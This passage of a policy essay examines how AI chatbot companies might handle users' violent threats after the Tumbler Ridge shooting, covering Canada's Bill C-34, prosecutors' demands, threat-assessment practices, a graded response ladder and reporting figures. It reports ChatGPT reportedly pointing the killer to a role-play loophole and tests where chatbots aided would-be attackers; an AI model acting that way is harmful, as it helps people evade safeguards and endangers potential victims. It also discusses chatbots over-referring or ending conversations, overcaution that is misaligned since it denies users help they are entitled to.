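Lior's *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026), as Cheon and colleagues describe it, proposes a narrow duty for AI companies to protect or warn, decided case by case. Unlike a rule about police referrals, this duty could lead a company to warn the intended victim, which nobody did in Tarasoff's case. It would also be flexible enough to cover unusual cases.

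The drawback is that courts would mostly see cases that ended in violence, where the warning signs look obvious in hindsight. They would seldom hear from people a company reported needlessly. A company that fears being sued only for failing to report will tend to report too much, so a duty of this kind would need to protect reviewers who made a reasonable decision and documented it. A company with hundreds of millions of users also doesn't have the relationship with each user that a therapist has with a patient.

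### What lawmakers and prosecutors want

Within weeks of the shooting, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa and said afterward that he was disappointed, and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation. Premier Eby called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police.

In June, the government introduced Bill C-34, which covers social media and AI chatbots. It would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly and require crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). A protocol could range from showing a helpline number to calling the police. British Columbia's attorney general at the time, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite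 shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)).

The bill may still change. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that in early December a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would consider amendments in the new year. Most of the debate it describes concerns age limits and online hate, not police referrals. The government's legal review, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect.

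In the United States, federal law still allows companies to report violent threats but doesn't require them to. Van Dort proposes a reporting duty modeled on the one for child sexual abuse material. Companies would send serious threats to a tipline, where experts would decide whether to involve the police. This would take the final decision away from a company worried about its reputation. She notes that European law already requires large platforms to tell the authorities about suspected serious threats to life or safety.

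The child protection system also shows what could go wrong with a violence tipline. A 2024 study that Cheon and colleagues cite found problems with the quality of reports and the number that police have to handle. That system at least starts with material that is often illegal in itself, whereas experts on a violence tipline would have to guess what a stranger intends. The current law requires companies to report material they know about but not to look for it, so a similar duty for violence could tempt them to look less.

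Marple prefers a system like the one in which banks file suspicious-activity reports about possible crimes. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the Treasury Department's financial crimes bureau. Banks can face penalties for failing to report but rarely for reporting too much. If AI companies had the same incentives, the police could receive a flood of reports about fiction and venting. Mike German, a former FBI agent, told the Times that officers can do little with reports that are not "timely, relevant and actionable."

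Twenty-one American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies on December 3, 2026, through the group Prosecutors Against Gun Violence. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that they want chatbots to refuse to give information that could aid gun violence, such as how to build untraceable guns. They also want companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms, and to refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams. The prosecutors want each company to publish its firearm policies in one place and keep auditing them.

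The letters are a request, not a legal demand, and much of what they ask for is sensible. Allowing alerts to go to a crisis team instead of the police is especially useful. The prosecutors also complain that OpenAI has no policy requiring it to alert the police, which is fair in that OpenAI wrote its current rule and can change it.

Their most distinctive request is for a "crisis protocol" that starts when a user shows both an interest in firearms and violent or suicidal intent. The user could not switch it off by calling the conversation role play. This would close the loophole that ChatGPT reportedly pointed out to the Tumbler Ridge killer. It would also stop a novelist who was flagged by mistake from explaining that the conversation is fiction, which is tolerable if the only consequence is that the chatbot refuses to discuss guns for the rest of the conversation. But a reviewer should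 consider whether the novelist is telling the truth before anyone calls the police.

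## Which threat assessment practices carry over to AI systems, and which do not?

An AI company can copy how schools and employers sort cases quickly, match the response to the evidence and keep records. Gathering facts and following up are much harder to copy, because a school sees a student again the next morning, while a company may never hear from a user again. The biggest gap is in intermediate responses. When an adult threatens someone else, a company can change what its chatbot says or call the police, but it has almost nobody to turn to for anything in between.

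### Practice by practice

| Practice | What it depends on in a school or workplace | Counterpart in a chat service | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage before judgment | Someone who can promptly ask the person for an explanation | The chatbot asks what the user meant, and a reviewer reads the flag in context | A face-to-face interview |
| Mixed team | Colleagues who know different things about the person | Reviewers, clinicians and threat assessors | Anyone who has met the user |
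| Fact-gathering | Witnesses, relatives and records | Earlier conversations and linked accounts | Nearly everything outside the service |
| Graded responses | Services to offer and some authority over the person | Safer replies, account limits, alerts and referrals | A service for adults who may harm others |
| Follow-up | Regular contact | Check-in messages and further review | Contact with a user who leaves or loses the account |
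| Records and review of outcomes | Case forms and later behavior that staff can see | A log of every decision | What happened to the person |

Triage is the easiest practice to copy, but AI companies should not copy the CSTAG rule that a team treats any threat it can't resolve as substantive. A school can follow this rule because it has few such cases and can soon learn more about each one. A company that did the same would treat a huge number of ambiguous messages as serious. It would do better to try the mildest response that might settle the matter, such as a question from the chatbot.

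A team drawn from several professions helps an AI company interpret its evidence but doesn't bring in new evidence. In a school, the counselor may know about a student's family and the police officer may have heard a rumor about a gun, whereas a psychologist and a lawyer at an AI company read the same log. Their training still matters, and Bélisle-Pipon objects in *Danger was flagged, but not reported* that software engineers and content moderators, rather than forensic psychologists, make these assessments. OpenAI says that mental health and behavioral experts help with its difficult cases.

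Some OpenAI employees wanted to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge user, but others decided against it. Bélisle-Pipon (2026) argues in *OpenAI’s Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working* that human reviewers are only as accountable as the institution around them. A company could make better use of such disagreements by recording them and letting any dissenting reviewer send the case to an outside assessor.

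Fact-gathering is the practice that carries over least well to a chat service. Diab points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that police had answered several mental health calls at the Tumbler Ridge shooter's home and had once seized guns there. OpenAI had only her conversations. A company could search the internet for more about its users, but it might investigate the wrong person, and no court would supervise the search.

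Graded responses are possible, though companies also use blunter rules. OpenAI describes a "zero-tolerance policy" for using its tools to assist in violence, and aims to revoke access immediately after a bannable offense. Immediate revocation makes sense for someone who wants help building a bomb, but treating every frightening remark the same way would repeat the mistake schools made with zero tolerance.

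AI services may be able to offer a weaker form of follow-up. The Jed Foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* recommends that services send young people in crisis a caring message 24 to 72 hours later, based on interventions that reduced suicide attempts. An automated message may not work as well, and it may not help someone who is thinking of attacking a coworker. Firstpost's *ChatGPT users showing extremist tendencies may soon be redirected* (2026) reports that developers in New Zealand are working on a tool that would direct ChatGPT users who show signs of violent extremism to human and AI support. If users accept the offer, someone other than the company could stay in touch with them.

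### A ladder of responses

The seven responses below are listed roughly by how much harm each would do if used by mistake, starting with the least harmful. A company doesn't have to try them in order. If someone credibly says he is outside his target's house with a gun, for example, the company should call the police at once.

| Response | Evidence it should need | Harm a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
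| Change in the chatbot's replies | The conversation turns toward real violence or weapons | A novelist or hobbyist gets a less useful answer |
| Crisis resources | The user seems distressed or afraid of what they may do | Irrelevant advice, which users learn to ignore |
| Clarifying exchange | A statement that could be a threat but has other plausible meanings | The user feels interrogated, or a leading question distorts the record |
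| Human review | An answer that doesn't settle the matter, or worrying details | A stranger reads private messages |
| Alert to a parent or chosen contact | A reviewer finds a credible concern and no sign that the contact would make things worse | Family conflict, exposure of a secret, or abuse |
| Mental health or threat assessment service | Credible signs that the user may hurt someone, with time for a careful response | Unwanted contact, a sensitive record, perhaps a forced hospital stay |
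| Police | Apparent intent with concrete preparation, or a credible immediate danger | Arrest, injury or death |

The first response requires no judgment about whether the user is dangerous, and companies could have improved it considerably. ASIS International describes tests by the campaign group CCDH in which eight of 10 leading chatbots helped would-be attackers in more than half of their responses. Claude discouraged violence in 76 percent of its responses and often offered crisis helplines.

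Crisis resources do little good if chatbots offer them indiscriminately. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* warns that companies afraid of lawsuits will end conversations, or will direct users to the 988 line even when nobody has mentioned suicide. Nearly a dozen US states now require companion chatbots to detect talk of self-harm and connect users to crisis services. None of these laws sets a specific threshold for ending a conversation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*.

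One California proposal, which also covers harm to others, would set out two levels of response. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis, a user's first "credible crisis expression" would trigger a warning and a referral to 988. After a second within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop replying until a human moderator had read the exchange in context and documented what to do. Human review would therefore depend on how often a user says something alarming. The bill would require only the warning and referral for a man who says once that he will shoot his wife tonight, even though a man who vents twice would get a review. The pause could also leave someone in crisis without a reply if reviewers are slow.

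Alerts to a user's chosen contact need an extra check when the danger is to someone else, because the contact may be the target. A man who plans to hurt his wife may have chosen her as his contact. She may urgently need a warning, but it should come with help to stay safe, not as a message suggesting that she check in on him.

### One conversation on the ladder

In an invented example, Owen loses his warehouse job and asks a chatbot to help him write a letter disputing the dismissal. He tells it that he could wring his former manager Lena's neck. The chatbot helps with the letter and leaves out the insults. Nobody needs to review the exchange, because many people say such things about a boss.

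A week later, Owen writes, "She'll get what's coming to her." The chatbot tells him that staff may read the conversation and contact others if someone seems to be in danger, then asks what he meant. He replies that he is filing a complaint with the labor board and pastes in a draft. His explanation is credible, so the matter can end there, as a transient threat would at school.

Then he mentions that he has bought a handgun. The purchase may be legal and unrelated to Lena, but together with his earlier messages it justifies human review.

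Invented numbers show why it doesn't yet justify more. Say that among people who write angrily about a former manager, there is one planner for every 100,000 others. If planners are 20 times as likely to mention buying a gun, the odds rise to one in 5,000. Different facts could now move the case in three directions:

- **Down.** The reviewer finds that Owen described a burglary at his home just before he bought the gun. He has also found a new job and stopped mentioning Lena. If planners are only twice as likely as other people to buy a gun in those circumstances, the odds are one to 50,000, and the reviewer dismisses the flag.
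- **Partway up.** Owen writes that he sits in his car at night with the gun and doesn't know whether he would use it on himself or on Lena. He needs to talk to a person that day, preferably a crisis team that can visit him. If none is available and he won't accept help, the police are the fallback, and the company should tell them that he seems suicidal.
- **To the top.** Owen asks which door the managers use after a late shift and when the parking lot empties. If planners are 200 times as likely to ask this, the odds reach one to 25. He then writes that he has given away his dog and that Lena will "pay for it in person." If that is 50 times as likely from a planner, the odds are two to one that he is planning an attack.

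In the last version, the company should call the police even though Owen hasn't named a date. A call before his final message might also be defensible. If the odds that he is a real planner are one to 25, the earlier call is worthwhile when reaching a real planner does at least 25 times as much good as a mistaken visit does harm.

Nobody has measured such ratios for chat logs. Multiplying them also assumes that each fact adds separate evidence, and often it doesn't. If Owen mentions a holster after mentioning the gun, the odds should barely change, because most people who buy a gun might also buy a holster. A claim that he was just kidding is believable after the remark about Lena's neck, but not after the questions about the parking lot.

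The level of concern can also fall after a referral. For example, the police may find that Owen's brother has taken the gun and that Owen has agreed to see a counselor. The company should then stop treating each angry message as a new emergency, but it can do that only if someone tells it what the police found.

### What a company would have to record and publish

To measure error rates, outsiders need figures for every stage, not only a count of referrals.

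| Subject | Record for each case | Publish |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | Date, software version, trigger, language and type of threat | Flags per million users and per million conversations |
| Reviews | Each reviewer's decision, reasons and any disagreement | Share dismissed, time taken, and agreement when two people review the same case |
| Referrals and alerts | Recipient, grounds, and exactly what the company sent | Totals by country, recipient and type of threat, with threats to the company's own staff listed separately |
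| Outcomes | What the recipient found at first contact, and any arrest, hospital stay or injury | Totals for each finding, including "no reply" |
| Missed cases | Whether the software had flagged users later known to have attacked someone | Number of known attackers, and how many the company had flagged, reviewed or referred |
| Group differences | Language, plus results from test messages in different dialects and styles | Flags, dismissals and false alarms by group, where the numbers are large enough |
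| Appeals | The user's explanation, the result and the time taken | Number of appeals and share that succeeded |
| Notice to the user | When the company told the user, or why it waited | Share of referred users told, and the typical delay |

The outcomes would be the most valuable part and the hardest to obtain. Police could record on a short form whether they found an attack plan, a weapon along with other evidence of intent, no threat, or too little to judge. A gun alone shouldn't count as evidence of a threat, because many harmless people own one.

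Missing police replies can greatly change the estimated positive predictive value. Suppose a company makes 200 referrals and police report back on 120, having found a real threat in 30. The positive predictive value is 25 percent among the cases with replies. Across all 200, it could be as low as 15 percent if none of the other 80 cases involved a real threat, or as high as 55 percent if all of them did. A company that published only the 25 percent figure would hide most of the uncertainty.

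Small numbers also make it hard to compare groups. If those 200 users wrote in 10 languages, there would be about 20 referrals per language, enough to detect only a large difference. Companies could pool several quarters of data, or publish differences at the flagging and review stages, where there are more cases. Police might record the race or disability of someone they visit, but a company shouldn't receive those details about a named user just to compile statistics. An independent auditor could combine the police and company records and release only totals.

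The company should also have outside assessors reread a random sample of dismissed flags without knowing the original decision. This would show whether reviewers routinely dismiss cases that a trained assessor would pursue, though not who later attacked someone. According to Diab, OpenAI told Canada's AI minister in March that it would reexamine past cases under its new protocols. Publishing how many of those cases it went on to refer would be a useful start, and its planned Community Safety Report is an obvious place to do so.

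Appeals can catch some mistakes that audits miss, because users may be able to supply context missing from the log. But users can't contest a referral they don't know about, so the company should tell them about it once that no longer endangers anyone or harms an investigation. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* calls for response deadlines and human review of high-risk complaints about chatbots' replies. Similar deadlines would make sense for appeals against bans and referrals.

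Canada's Bill C-34, as published by the Parliament of Canada, would require large chatbot services to submit a safety plan that includes their criteria, if any, for notifying the police. The plan would also state how many notifications the service made, to which agencies and in what circumstances, but the public version would omit the circumstances.

The bill leaves large gaps. Its count of "flags" covers users' complaints about the chatbot, not the software's flags on users. The plan doesn't have to include what police found or a breakdown by group, though regulations could add both. Accredited researchers could request companies' data, but companies couldn't tell them about the circumstances of police notifications. That restriction protects investigations, but it applies even when none has begun, and it would keep researchers from checking whether the referrals were justified. Delaying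 access until a case closes would be a better compromise.

### Should a company hand cases over early or rarely act?

One objection to this ladder is that a company can't manage a case as a school does. It can't visit Owen, talk to his brother or take away the gun. On this view, the company should hand the case over early, because nobody who could help knows about Owen while the review continues.

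The facts Diab gives about Tumbler Ridge support this view. If the police already knew about the shooter's mental health crises and the guns in her home, a report from OpenAI might have given them the remaining information they needed to recognize the threat. It might also have changed nothing, since the people who knew the most had not prevented the attack.

Referring a case to someone also doesn't ensure that they will manage it. Police officers may visit once, find no crime and leave. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose lab developed the AI therapy program Therabot, wants more clinical oversight that manages risks "rather than trying to hand them off to external parties," according to the Geisel School of Medicine's *When Should AI Chatbots Call the Cops?* (2026). His argument is a good one for supervised mental health services, but a general chatbot company has no clinical relationship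 with its users and shouldn't pretend to have one in order to keep a dangerous case to itself.

Diab draws the opposite conclusion from the same lack of context. Diab argues that a company that sees only fragments of language shouldn't have a legal duty to report threats, because it would tend to send police anything ambiguous. One expert made a similar point, telling the Canadian radio station CKOM that police "don't have the capacity to receive all of that."

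This argument is persuasive about calling the police over angry words, but much less so about milder responses. The company can stop its chatbot from describing how to ambush someone without knowing whether Owen is dangerous. Some evidence also needs little context. If a man has just bought a gun, says a named woman will pay, and asks about her movements, that is worrying whatever his school records or medical history might show.

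It is reasonable to act readily when a mistake would have minor consequences, and to hand a case over promptly once there are signs that someone is preparing to cause harm. It also matters a great deal who receives the case.

### Proposals for an independent recipient

Bélisle-Pipon proposes an independent digital safety commission, staffed by trained threat assessors, to receive the most worrying cases. A company would not make the final decision itself or trigger an immediate armed police response. Van Dort's American tipline would work similarly.

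Diab compares such a body to Canada's financial intelligence agency, which receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions and decides what to pass on. The new body could reduce overreporting and make someone publicly accountable for the decisions. But Diab objects that companies would still have to scan private conversations, and that the body would judge the same fragments of conversation.

The second problem depends partly on how the body is designed. Staff who only read the log would add little to a good internal review. They would add much more if they could phone the user, check police records within legal limits, and ask a local clinician to visit. The British center for people fixated on public figures is a better model than a financial intelligence agency because it puts police and mental health staff in one office.

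Such a body would need only about 30 full-time assessors, plus managers and local services to carry out visits, if it received 10,000 reports a year and spent an average of five hours on each. Its workload would be much heavier if the law penalized only underreporting. It would also need round-the-clock staff, a way to send reports of immediate danger straight to the police, and partners in other countries.

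Bill C-34 would create a regulator called the Digital Safety Commission, but companies would still send individual reports to the police. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* lists the commission's tasks, which include enforcing the law and writing guidelines on when companies should notify the national police. The guidelines would cover cases with "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk of death or serious injury, and the bill doesn't limit them to imminent danger.

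The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* predicts that companies will send false positives to the police to avoid fines of up to 3 percent of their global revenue. The campaign group is right that vague duties and large fines encourage caution. One provision requires companies to interrupt the chat and direct the user to a service where a human being is available at that moment. It doesn't require them to send the service the user's name or messages, so the group is wrong to read it as a duty to refer conversations to crisis services, possibly including the police.

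Members of Parliament could still give the commission a triage role when they consider amendments in the new year. But The Canadian Press reported in June that the commission would take about 18 months to set up once the bill becomes law. If the bill passes early in 2027, the commission would be ready in the second half of 2028 at the earliest.
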